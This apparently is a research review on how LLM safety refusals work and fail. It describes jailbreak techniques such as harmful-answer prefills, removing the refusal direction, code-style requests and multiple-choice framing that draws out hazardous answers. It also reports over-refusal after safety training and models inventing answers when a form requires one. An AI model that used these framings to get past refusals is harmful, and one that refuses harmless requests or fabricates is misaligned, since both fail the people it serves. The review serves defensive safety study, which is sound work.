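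When $\epsilon=0.5$, the bound is uninformative because it reduces to $\|A\|_F^2<1$, which is true of every softmax Jacobian. In the worked example, a later token with a probability of 0.5 has a gradient of 0.5, which is just over half that of the first token, rather than a fiftieth. A long refusal has hundreds of later tokens, so their combined effect could easily exceed that of the opening.

The researchers acknowledge that the measurements support only a "soft" version of their assumption. They reasonably point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings mean the same thing. After "I cannot help with your", a model may split its probability between "request" and "question" and still be almost certain to continue refusing. Training on that token then mostly teaches it which word to use. The earlier finding that base models seldom gave harmful replies after "I apologize,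 but I cannot" also suggests that they are much more consistent in meaning than in exact wording. But the theorem is about exact tokens, so it doesn't cover this softer version.

The theorem has two other limits. It requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of training steps grows, which caps how far training can move the model in total, so longer or stronger training could affect the later tokens. It also assumes that training succeeds at the opening, and proves only that late positions stay close to the base model.

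The explanation still seems broadly right. If so, more training on ordinary refusals shouldn't help much with later positions, because those refusals contain few surprising late tokens. Training should reach deeper if the data has late positions where the model doesn't expect the desired token.

### Teaching a model to recover

Qi and colleagues created such data with what they call safety recovery examples. Each one combines a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$. The text begins with a step of the harmful answer, breaks off and continues "I cannot fulfill your request". People wouldn't write this and models wouldn't produce it, so neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning would normally include it. The training minimises

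$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

The first term rewards refusing after a harmful start. The second keeps the model's replies $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$ unchanged. The value of $k$ is zero half of the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.2.

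This training used only 256 harmful requests but changed Llama-2-7B-Chat considerably. Prefills of five to 40 tokens, which had produced harmful answers about half the time, now did so at most 4.5% of the time. In the test that kept the worst of many sampled replies, harmful compliance fell to 11.3%, about a fifth of its earlier level. It fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%, against an automated search for text that weakens refusal. The model also diverged more from its base model at later positions in harmful answers.

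The retraining lowered the measured quality of Llama's replies only slightly. When a judge compared each model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model, it preferred the original Llama's 51.8% of the time and the retrained model's 49.5%. However, fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the new training. Recovery training also leaves a model open to being redirected after it has started to refuse. Lyu and colleagues reduced this weakness by training on refusals interrupted at random points.

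### Refusing at any position

A recovery example contains only one switch from harmful text to refusal. DeRTa, the method that Yuan, Jiao and colleagues propose, adds a switch at every token of the harmful answer:

$$-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{<k})-\sum_{t=1}^{|h|}\log\pi_\theta(\text{“sorry”}\mid x,h_{<t})$$

The first term is a recovery example. The sum trains the model to give "sorry" a high probability as the next token at every position in the answer. An ordinary model gives "sorry" a very low probability in the middle of a list of instructions, so the gradient on that token's logit is close to 1 at each of these positions. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model doesn't learn to write them.

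The researchers trained the base version of LLaMA3-70B in this way and tested it with six methods of getting past refusal. The model complied with an average of 8.8% of harmful requests, compared with 70.6% after ordinary safety training. Average scores on mathematics, general knowledge and open-ended tasks hardly changed (81.4 and 81.9).

They also tested the two terms separately. After ordinary training, the model complied with 86.0% of harmful requests written as code to complete, and with recovery examples alone it complied with 88.0%. Training on "sorry" at every position cut the rate to 28.0%, and using both terms cut it to 21.5%. Direct preference optimisation on the same safety data didn't help with these requests, although it had the full harmful answers to learn from. That is what one would expect from Lyu and colleagues' argument, though the code requests also differ from the training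 data in other ways.

DeRTa also moved more refusals past the start of the reply. After ordinary training, 20% of refusal words in safe replies came later than the start, compared with 50% to 55% after training with the DeRTa variants. This is better evidence for refusal position bias than the counts from the Llama-3 chat models, because the researchers changed the positions of refusals in the data and the model's behaviour changed accordingly.

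A late refusal is of little use if the harmful content comes before it. When the researchers applied a stricter standard that counted even a partial set of harmful steps as a failure, the average failure rate rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%, so most of the late refusals followed harmless text.

The main drawback was over-refusal. On XSTest, a set of questions that includes harmless ones that sound dangerous, the over-refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 borderline examples to the training data brought it down to 18.0%, but harmful compliance rose to 13.2%. Those 200 examples came from XSTest, and the test used the remaining questions, so the fix might work less well on harmless questions of a different kind.

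### Training without the refusal direction

Recovery examples and DeRTa change the text that a model trains on. DeepRefusal, the method in Xie and colleagues' paper, also changes the model's activations during training. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length one, and $h$ now stands for the activations at one layer and token, then

$$h'=h-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h$$

removes the part of $h$ that points along that direction. DeepRefusal does this at random layers and tokens while training the model to refuse anyway. The idea is that many methods of getting past refusal work by suppressing this direction, so a model that learns to refuse without it should be harder to manipulate. The training also includes recovery examples, with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

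The researchers compared DeepRefusal with other training methods on Llama3-8B. The first three columns of the table show harmful compliance under different conditions, and the last shows scores out of ten on a conversation benchmark.

| Training | After a prefill | Code-style requests | Refusal direction removed | Over-refusal | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 86.8% | 87.1% | 92.5% | not given | 6.89 |
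| More ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 58.8% | 83.5% | 39.5% | 6.27 |
| Recovery examples | 3.0% | 46.7% | 77.7% | 20.0% | 6.28 |
| DeepRefusal | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 29.0% | 5.94 |

More training on ordinary refusals barely helped after a prefill, as the argument about late tokens predicts. Recovery examples almost solved that problem but left the model vulnerable when the researchers removed its refusal direction. DeepRefusal did well on all three tests but had the lowest conversation score, although about two-thirds of that loss also occurred with training on ordinary refusals. General knowledge was almost unaffected, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 72.4%.

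DeepRefusal's results were less consistent on other models. After the training, Mistral-7B still complied with 73.5% of the code-style requests, and Llama2-7B complied with 36.9% of requests when the researchers removed its refusal direction. Choosing how often to remove the direction during training also involves a trade-off. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 1 increased over-refusal on Llama3-8B from 28.5% to 49.5%.

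When the researchers left out the recovery examples and kept the random removal, harmful compliance after a prefill was 83.7%, almost as high as in the original model. Yet this version still never complied when they removed its refusal direction. So "deep" alignment covers at least two abilities, refusing without the usual internal signal and stopping once a harmful answer has begun, and training the first doesn't guarantee the second.

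It is less clear whether these methods would help with short answers. Much of their benefit comes from teaching the model to refuse later in a reply, which can't help when the answer is one letter. They also train the model's choice of first token, so they might make it more likely to refuse from the start, but none of these experiments restricted the model to one-letter answers.

### Refusals without "I cannot"

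These remedies all still teach the model stock phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether safety training needs such phrases. They split the refusals in a safety dataset into a statement ("I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that") and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. They then fine-tuned base models on different combinations, using 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones.

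The results for Llama-3.1-8B are below. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, so lower is better. XSTest-Safe and OKTest contain harmless requests that sound harmful, so higher is better.

| Safety replies in training | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest-Safe | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Statement and rationale | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
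| Rationale only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| One-sentence rationale | 2% | 5% | 74% | 65% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and rationale | 2% | 4% | 44% | 46% |
| Varied statements and rationale | 2% | 2% | 55% | 55% |

A model trained on rationales alone refused harmful requests about as reliably as one trained on both statements and rationales, and it helped with many more harmless ones. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on both apologised and refused, while the model trained only on rationales gave instructions. On four harder benchmarks, which include disguised requests, the two models complied with 21% and 20% of harmful requests on average.

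Compliance on MaliciousInstruct, however, was usually a few points higher when training left out the statements. With 512 safety examples instead of 256, Mistral-7B's compliance was 12% without the statements and 3% with them, though the gap narrowed to one point with 2,048 examples.

Rationales are longer than bare refusal statements, so Kim and Kim tested whether length explained the difference by cutting each rationale to its first sentence. The shortened rationales averaged 98 characters, compared with 89 for the statements, and kept their advantage in all four model families tested. Replies with both a rationale and a statement were the longest, but models trained on them behaved more like those trained on statements alone.

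With "Let's think step by step" added to each test prompt and no retraining, the model trained on statements and rationales helped with 41% of the XSTest-Safe questions instead of 39%, and the rationale-only model helped with 72% instead of 71%. A general cue to reason didn't undo the effect of the stock phrase, but adding such a cue is a much weaker intervention than training a model to reason over safety rules.

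Putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale removed most of the benefit, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusal. Kim and Kim suggest that the model came to associate the fixed phrase with refusing. Varying the wording of the refusal statement helped somewhat, as did moving it from the beginning to the middle or end. A fixed opening, whatever its wording, seems to let the model learn a shortcut from alarming words in the request to a standard reply.

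This qualifies the first premise of the argument about short answers, because safety training often produces refusal openings but doesn't have to. A model can learn to turn down harmful requests without ever training on "I cannot". The rationale-only models still may not be deeply aligned, since their first few words could matter just as much as in other models. When asked for help with something dangerous, one of them began its reply "It is highly illegal and dangerous", which is also an opening, and Kim and Kim didn't test what happens if a prefill replaces it.

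The premise is therefore better supported as a claim about the start of the reply than as a claim about particular phrases. Researchers who measure refusal by searching for "I" or "sorry" could miss a refusal that begins with "It". Opening with an explanation instead of an apology doesn't make short answers any safer, because explaining why a request is dangerous takes at least as much room as apologizing.

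## What happens to refusal when the model must choose an option

Language models often refuse open questions about hazardous knowledge. When Epifantsev and colleagues gave models the same questions with four options and looked for a letter as the answer, the models almost never refused. They answered the questions they usually refused when asked openly about as accurately as the ones they never refused, so they were using knowledge that they decline to give in full sentences.

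A multiple-choice question differs from an open one in several ways at once, and each difference suggests its own explanation for the missing refusals:

- The reply has no room for words. Declining takes at least a few words, and the format allows one letter. If this is the reason, refusal should return as soon as the model may write freely, even with the options still there.
- The format instruction exerts pressure. Developers train models to follow instructions, and "only the letter" pulls against the training to refuse. If so, a firmer instruction should reduce refusal further, even when the options and the length stay the same.
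- The options change the question. Instead of deciding whether to answer, the model works out which answer is best. If so, listing options should reduce refusal even without a demand for a short reply.
- A bare letter does little harm, and the model may be right to give one. If so, it should start refusing when the user also wants an explanation.

More than one of these could be true, and most experiments change several things together.

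### Three hundred questions in seven forms

Chen and colleagues varied the format of harmful requests in enough steps to test some of these predictions. They wrote 300 questions in Chinese, 60 each on public order, deceiving institutions, violence, property crime and privacy, and translated them into English. Each question asks how to do something harmful and has four options, all of which are harmful but plausible answers rather than refusals.

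The researchers put every question to 14 models in seven formats, most of which add one demand to the previous format. They ran one model, Qwen3-8B, both with and without thinking, which makes 15 settings. GPT-4o graded the replies and agreed with human graders on 96.0% of a sample of 300. Under the paper's definition, a reply that gives only an option's letter doesn't count as harmful compliance. A stricter measure counts only replies with concrete reasoning or practical detail that would help someone do harm.

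The table gives averages over the 15 settings, which follow from the paper's counts for each type of harm.

| What the prompt contains | Chinese | English | Chinese, detailed | English, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The open question | 5.0% | 6.0% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Four options as well | 9.2% | 12.5% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| The label "multiple-choice question" | 23.8% | 31.4% | 20.7% | 23.7% |
| A request for the most likely option | 39.1% | 42.7% | 35.4% | 33.4% |
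| A request for a detailed reason | 56.3% | 55.9% | 53.4% | 51.7% |
| A request for a concrete procedure | 35.0% | 50.8% | 33.4% | 47.6% |
| A request for a better method, if any | 32.6% | 46.8% | 31.6% | 44.1% |

On the Chinese questions, GPT-4o's harmful compliance rose from 1.0% for the open question to 31.0% at the peak, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 0.0% to 72.3%. The newer models varied widely. GPT-5 never exceeded 1.7% in Chinese or 4.3% in English, and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below 6% in both, but Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 43.3% in Chinese and 34.7% in English. These newer models all date from 2025, so the figures don't describe the latest models.

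Shortness alone can't explain this pattern, because the peak came when the prompt asked for a detailed reason, which left plenty of room for a refusal. More than nine in ten of the replies counted as harmful there also met the stricter standard. The fourth explanation, that the models gave a letter because it would help nobody, doesn't fit these replies either, since the models justified their choice at length. However, the grader's instructions accept a reasoned argument for a harmful option as detail, so meeting the stricter standard doesn't always mean giving step-by-step help.

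The height of the peak is less certain than its existence. The scoring doesn't count a bare reply such as "B", but it does count the same choice when the prompt also asks for a reason and the model gives one. Scoring could therefore account for some of the rise from 39.1% to 56.3% in Chinese. Llama-3.1-8B, which jumped from 16.0% to 78.0% at this step, is an obvious candidate for this effect.

Compliance fell again when the prompt also demanded a concrete procedure, by 21.4 percentage points on average in Chinese but only 5.1 in English. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 78.0% to 6.0% in Chinese and from 70.0% to 49.7% in English. A request for a procedure looks more like the harmful requests in ordinary safety training, which may be why refusal returns. Compliance would also fall if models roughly weighed how much harm a reply could do. Neither idea explains why it fell so much more in Chinese than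 in English.

### Options and the instruction to choose

GPT-4o's results on the Chinese questions nearly separate the effect of the options from that of the instruction. Harmful compliance was 1.0% with the open question, 1.3% with options but no instruction, and 8.7% with an instruction to give an answer and a detailed explanation but no options. It rose to 31.0% when the model was given the options and told to choose one and explain. The combination raised compliance much more than either change alone. The comparison is imperfect because a prompt without options can't ask for a choice, so its instruction had to be different.

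The averages in the table are consistent with this. In Chinese, listing the options raised compliance by about four points. Calling the prompt a multiple-choice question and asking for the most likely option then raised it by another 30 points, with the options unchanged.

The models seem to have compared the options rather than just picking a position. When the researchers shuffled the options, GPT-4o chose the same answer as before in 66.7% of the cases where it complied both times, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

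In another test, Chen and colleagues kept the harmful questions and the peak format but replaced the harmful options with harmless ones. Detailed compliance in the four models tested fell from between 26.7% and 71.0% to 2.0% or less, although the models still usually picked an option. The researchers conclude that the quiz format alone doesn't explain the loss of safety. That is true in a sense, but the rate could hardly have stayed high when the options the models picked were harmless.

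To me the more useful point in this control is about safe answers.

Requiring a model to choose from fixed options can prevent legal suggestions as well as refusals. An open how-to question lets a model suggest something legal, as the models in the paper's examples did. When all four options are harmful, the only safe reply is to reject the question.

### Questions that models wrote

Listing the options has a much larger effect on questions that models wrote. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 each write 300 more questions in Chinese, again with four options. On GPT-5's questions, listing the options raised Claude Sonnet 4's harmful compliance from 5.3% to 91.3%, GPT-4o's from 10.3% to 89.3% and GPT-5's own from 5.3% to 59.7%. The prompts did not tell the model to choose or limit the length of its answer, so neither factor can explain these increases.

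Scoring may explain some of them. A reply counts as harmful if it prefers one harmful option to another, and an open question has no options. The researchers didn't apply their stricter measure to these questions, so it is unclear how many of the replies contained detailed help. They also suggest that questions from stronger models are closer to the boundary between harmful and acceptable.

Even so, a good score on one set of questions evidently doesn't carry over to another. GPT-5's highest rate was 1.7% on the human-written Chinese questions, 12.0% on Gemini's, 49.3% on Qwen's and 82.7% on its own.

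### Adding a way to refuse

If models comply because none of the options is a refusal, adding one should make them refuse more often. Chen and colleagues added a fifth option, a plain statement of refusal, to the English questions in the peak format.

| Model | Harmful options only | With a refusal option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
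| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

Five of the six models almost entirely stopped complying, mostly by choosing the new option. Since the peak format already let them write sentences, and so gave them room to refuse, the option probably worked by signalling that refusal was an acceptable answer. A safety preamble, which told GPT-4o to put safety and ethics first but added no option, also cut its compliance from 34.3% to 1.3%.

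Llama-3.1-8B chose the refusal option only 2.0% of the time, refused in its own words another 33.3% of the time, and complied in the rest. Fine-tuning worked better for this model. The researchers trained it on 420 questions in the peak format, of which 210 were harmful and paired with refusals and 210 were harmless. Harmful compliance on 60 new questions fell from 65.0% to zero, and the model refused none of 60 harmless ones. An earlier attempt without the harmless examples had made it refuse ordinary quiz questions, so it had learned to refuse based on the format rather than the content. The test was small, but it suggests that part of the problem is that safety training contains few refusals in this format.

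Telling a model that it may abstain is less effective when the options are merely wrong. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) replaced the correct options with meaningless text and told GPT-4o that it could reply "no answer". GPT-4o still chose an option about 40% of the time. This fits the idea that a list of options leads a model to rank them, even when none is correct.

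### Thinking before choosing

Qwen3-8B allows a rare direct comparison because it was tested on the same harmful questions with and without thinking. Its highest rate of harmful compliance in Chinese was 86.7% with thinking and 96.0% without. In English, it was 99.7% with thinking and 98.3% without. The difference between the two settings was larger in the milder formats.

| What the prompt adds | Chinese, thinking | Chinese, no thinking | English, thinking | English, no thinking |
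|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (open question) | 1.3% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Four options | 10.0% | 12.3% | 55.7% | 23.0% |
| The multiple-choice label | 33.3% | 38.3% | 95.0% | 63.7% |
| The most likely option | 58.0% | 64.3% | 99.3% | 76.3% |
| A detailed reason | 86.7% | 96.0% | 98.3% | 97.7% |
| A concrete procedure | 53.7% | 66.3% | 99.7% | 98.3% |

In Chinese, thinking slightly reduced compliance in every format shown here. In English, it more than doubled compliance when the prompt only listed options, and raised it by 31 points when the prompt was labeled a multiple-choice question. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning alone may not restore refusal. The model may have used its reasoning to compare the options.

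This result comes from one small model, and the researchers didn't examine what the model wrote while thinking. It still counts against the claim that any text before the answer restores refusal.

### Harmless questions with bad options

Several other studies use multiple-choice questions to test safety but don't measure refusal of harmful requests. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) asked 50 harmless questions, such as how to dispose of used motor oil, and offered only two answers to each, both bad or dangerous. Every prompt told the model to respond with only A or B. One version of the prompt also warned that the answer might not be among the options, another told the model that it must choose one, and a third added neither instruction.

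| Model | With a warning | No further instruction | Told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94% | 80% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 96% | 82% |

The figures are the shares of questions on which the model rejected both options. The questions, the options and the demand for a single letter stayed the same, so the differences show the effect of the instruction alone. For GPT-4o, the share was 20 percentage points lower with an order to choose than with no further instruction, a difference of ten questions out of 50.

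The middle column shows that GPT-4o broke the letter-only rule 88% of the time to say that neither option was safe, so a written demand for a letter doesn't prevent a model from objecting. *My Answer is C* (2024) also gives examples of models that refused in words when asked for an option. But rejecting bad advice on cleaning or storage is different from refusing a harmful request, because the user wants a safe answer and the model helps by pointing out that there isn't one. Chen and colleagues make a related point about their own questions, whose harmful options do answer what the user asked.

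GPT-4o was much less likely to reject the options on arithmetic questions. Given a simple sum and two wrong answers, it always picked one of them when there was no warning, and nearly always did even when there was one. In one of the paper's tests, removing the instruction to answer with only a letter raised the share of questions on which the model objected or gave the right sum from 9.1% to 83.6%. Asking for reasoning first also helped considerably on arithmetic. People can make the same mistake. Of 50 volunteers who took a quiz with three such trick questions, 14 noticed none of them.

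In the multiple-choice task in *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024), the model sees a harmful request with two replies, a refusal and a harmful answer, and must say which is better. Llama-3-8B gave harmful replies to only 2.1% of the plain requests but failed this test 66.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Declining to choose also counts as a failure and accounted for 13.9 points of Llama-2-13B's 31.6% failure rate, so a high failure rate can partly reflect caution. When asked to reason before choosing, 11 of the 13 models did worse. This is evidence of how well models judge replies, but it doesn't show whether they would have refused the requests.

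*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same benchmark items on five models. Scores on the multiple-choice versions were 4.8 points lower for social bias and 19.6 points lower for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but 9.2 points higher for general knowledge. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while another model judged the open-ended ones. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps to measurement and not to a change in the models' underlying safety. The format experiment didn't test refusal of harmful requests, but the same caution applies to any comparison of refusal between the two formats. In his wider study, using a keyword search instead of a model judge to detect refusals would have changed four of five findings, sometimes reversing them.

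### Forms with required fields

Business software more often has a model fill in a form than pick a letter. The form is usually JSON, a standard text format with named fields, and a schema specifies what each field may contain. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer constrained decoding for such schemas.

The best evidence on how such forms affect a model's willingness to decline comes from a study of honesty. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) asked 13 models about the public reaction to a social media post. The input showed how many people had replied but not what they wrote, so the only honest response was that there was no evidence. The models answered in prose, in a schema that accepted "insufficient evidence", or in one that required a definite answer. The table shows how often four commercial models made up a reaction.

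| Model | Prose | Schema with a way out | Schema without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |

GPT-5.5 behaved as the lack-of-room explanation predicts. It was honest whenever the format allowed it and never when the format didn't. In a second test, it filled in a form about customer calls without a transcript, with the same input and instruction for each of two fields. It invented the customer's mood, which it had to pick from a fixed list, in all 20 cases. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted free text and it could write that no quote was available.

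The two Claude models with low rates in the last column achieved them by breaking the format. In all 40 trials, Haiku explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the form, and Opus did so in 39 of 53. This is better for a person reading the reply, but a program that expects valid JSON would treat it as an error. In the customer-call test, Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status reporting insufficient data. A developer could write a program to detect that status, much as a program can check the separate refusal field in OpenAI's interface.

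All nine open models in the study invented answers in at least 60% of trials, even when the schema accepted "insufficient evidence". Usman also tested five of them with software that enforced the schema but still allowed that answer. In 203 trials, they never gave it for the three fields that mattered. He concludes that these models decline to use an available option. But the same five models had invented answers in 82% to 100% of the prose trials, so the format had little room to make them less honest.

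These results don't measure refusal of harmful requests, which developers train separately from admitting ignorance, but they do show that the content of a schema can determine whether users see a model's reservations. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that strict schemas can replace visible formatting errors with correctly formatted but wrong decisions in small models, while schemas with space for a rationale improved accuracy.

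A deployed system can also refuse without using the answer field. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a provider's filter on incoming requests, the model's own written refusal, and a filter on finished output. Limiting the answer to one letter restricts only the written refusal. The request filter can still block the request, but the output filter has very little information to use if the output is only "C". The same design problem is more serious for tool calls, where the output triggers an action.

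### Length on its own

Hardly any of this research varies only the length of the reply. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) come fairly close in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, using harmless tasks. They asked 16 open models to label texts, for example by how offensive they were, often from the point of view of a particular kind of person. The models were allowed to answer freely, told to give only the label, or told to give only the label and that they had to pick one. The possible labels were the same each time and no answer could do much harm, so the lack of room and the pressure of the instruction remain as explanations for any difference in refusal.

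On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5-32B refused 52.0% of the time when it could answer freely, and Gemma-2-9B refused 39.7%. Their averages across all three formats were almost exactly a third of those rates, at 17.3% and 13.2%. If the formats had equal weight, as the sampling intended, these models hardly ever refused in the two restricted formats. Asking for only the label was therefore enough to remove their refusals, without an order to choose. This was an improvement because the refusals were unnecessary.

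The two Llama-2 models don't follow the general trend of refusing less when they must choose an option. Llama-2-7B refused 60.9% of the time when free to answer but averaged 76.5% across the formats, so it must have refused more often when restricted. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues nevertheless cite it as an example of the trend. They detected refusals from the opening words, so they may have missed some that came later in a long answer.

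Another GPT-4o result is the closest thing to a test of how reply length affects compliance with harmful requests. Chen and colleagues removed the demand for an explanation from the peak format and asked for only the option. Harmful compliance was 30.0%, compared with 31.0% when the prompt asked for a detailed reason. Taken at face value, these figures show that reply length made almost no difference once the prompt included options and an instruction to choose.

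The scoring makes that result hard to interpret. If bare letters don't count as harmful compliance, a prompt that asks only for a letter should have produced a rate near zero. Either GPT-4o added more than the prompt requested, or the graders counted some bare letters. Under the paper's instructions, human graders count any selection of a harmful option, which conflicts with the paper's main definition. The results at the peak hardly depend on this, because 30.0% of GPT-4o's replies there also met the stricter standard.

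Other comparisons do not isolate the effect of answer length on refusal. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses one prompt that asks for an answer without explanation and another that asks for reasoning first, so the longer reply also gives the model a chance to think. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares short and long refusals to test whether length affects a grader's safety score, not whether it affects the model's willingness to refuse.

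Length is also hard to isolate because a limit can affect the first token only if the prompt announces it or the software rules out certain tokens. To test length fairly, researchers would have to give the model the same harmful request without options and ask, in equally firm terms, for one word, one sentence or one paragraph.

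## How a demand for one letter suppresses refusal inside the model

Epifantsev and colleagues didn't vary reply length in that way, but they did separate the answer options from the instruction to give only a letter. They also looked inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to see how that instruction affects refusal. Qwen's thinking mode was off, so both models had to answer at once.

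### The questions and the two formats

The questions come from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) present in *The WMDP Benchmark* as an indirect measure of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, one of them correct. The version that Epifantsev and colleagues used has 1,273 questions in biology, 408 in chemistry and 1,987 in cybersecurity.

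For the open-ended format, the researchers removed the answer options and reworded any question that depended on them. They asked Llama each question ten times and Qwen eight times, with some randomness in the sampling, and searched the replies for phrases such as "I cannot". For the multiple-choice format, they used a system prompt that told the model to output only a letter, and recorded the most probable next token.

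Even in the open-ended format, Llama refused in only 3,713 of 36,680 replies (10%) and Qwen in only 375 of 29,344 (1.3%). But Llama refused some questions most of the time, and when asked to answer those same questions with a letter, it did so about as accurately as it answered the rest.

Besides their options, the two formats differed in their system prompts and scoring. If a model has a 30% chance of refusing, about three in ten sampled replies will be refusals, but a test that records only the most probable token will show none. Near-zero refusal in the multiple-choice format could therefore hide some remaining tendency to refuse.

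### The instruction matters more than the options

A further experiment avoids both problems. It used 154 questions that Llama usually refused in the open-ended format but answered correctly when given options, and measured the probability that Llama's reply would start with "I". Llama started 99.5% of its refusals to open-ended questions with "I", but only 1.7% of its other replies.

When the prompt contained the question, the four options and a cue for the answer, "I" had a probability of about 0.5. Adding a sentence that described the task as multiple choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52. When the prompt also contained an instruction to answer with only a letter, the probability of "I" fell to about 0.05 and the probability of the correct letter rose to about 0.75. Three wordings of the instruction had the same effect, and putting it in the system prompt or the user's message made no difference.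 On 40 questions, Qwen also settled on a letter only when the prompt demanded one.

This is the most convincing result in the paper, because the instruction changed while the question and options stayed the same. It also agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that options alone had little effect on compliance for questions written by people. Llama evidently still refuses when given a list of options, and most of the drop in refusals comes from the instruction that test-makers add so they can score answers automatically. Labels and form fields usually come with a similar instruction, so they may well have a similar effect, though this experiment covered only letters.

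The experiment can't show whether the model refuses less because it lacks room to refuse or because the order is firm, since all three wordings made the letter the entire reply. Asking for a letter followed by any comments would help separate the two explanations.

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so if the correct letter has a probability of 0.75, "I", the word that would begin a refusal, can have at most 0.25. Any instruction that makes a letter very likely must therefore make "I" unlikely, even if the model's internal tendency to refuse hasn't changed. Output probabilities can't show whether that tendency has weakened or has only been outweighed by a stronger one, which is the reason to look at activations.

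### Reading the prediction layer by layer

Each of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B adds its output to a vector of activations, and the model converts this vector into token probabilities after the last layer. A "lens" does the same conversion after an earlier layer to estimate what the model would predict if it stopped there.

The original method, called the logit lens, applies the model's own final conversion step to the earlier activations. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found this unreliable, partly because different layers can represent the same information in different ways. Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer $\ell$:

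$$p^{(\ell)}(y\mid x)=\operatorname{softmax}\!\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h^{(\ell)}+b_\ell)\big)_y$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the list of activations after layer $\ell$, $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ make up the correction, $\mathrm{LN}$ rescales the result, and $W_U$ is the model's own table for turning activations into token scores. Training adjusts the correction to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. In one small model, the features that most influenced the lens also tended to most influence the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

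Epifantsev and colleagues trained one tuned lens on multiple-choice prompts and another on open-ended ones. On multiple-choice prompts, Llama's probability for the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of "I", which often begins a refusal, stayed near zero throughout. The letter's curve looked the same whether or not Llama usually refused the question in the open-ended format. On open-ended prompts, the probability of "I" rose gradually from about layer 11 to layer 25, and it rose further for questions that Llama mostly refused. Qwen showed the same pattern in later layers. The letter appeared at layers 22 to 25, and refusal built up from layer 16 to layer 35.

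The researchers describe this as a fast process that chooses an answer and a slow one that builds up to a refusal. In both models, though, refusal starts to build in the open-ended format several layers before the letter appears in the multiple-choice format, so an earlier start doesn't explain why the model gives the letter. If the two processes simply ran in parallel, "I" should gain some probability at layers 11 to 14 of Llama before the letter overtakes it, but it doesn't.

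The flat curve for "I" is weaker evidence than it looks. A lens is trained to reproduce the model's final predictions, and in the multiple-choice format the model almost never predicts "I". A lens trained only on such prompts could learn to give "I" a low probability at every layer, even if the activations contained some sign of refusal. Belrose and colleagues trained theirs on general text, and using one such lens for both formats would make the comparison fairer. The gradual rise in the open-ended format may also be partly an effect of averaging, because sharp jumps at different layers look like a slope when averaged.

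### Distance from the refusal direction

Activations don't have to add up to one, so measuring them directly avoids the arithmetic problem. The researchers extracted a refusal direction from BeaverTails, a separate collection of safety prompts, and confirmed that adding or removing it changed Llama's refusals as expected. They computed the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations for each WMDP question. The table gives the results for Llama at layer 11, where the signal was clearest.

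| Prompts | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless reference prompts | about 0.03 |
| Mostly refused questions, multiple choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| The same questions, open-ended | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Harmful reference prompts | about 0.34 |

In the multiple-choice format, questions that Llama usually refuses look almost the same on this measure as harmless prompts, and the same as WMDP questions that Llama never refuses. In the open-ended format, by contrast, the cosine rises with the refusal rate. This is good evidence that the multiple-choice format weakens the refusal signal itself, rather than only making a letter more likely at the last step than the "I" that begins a refusal.

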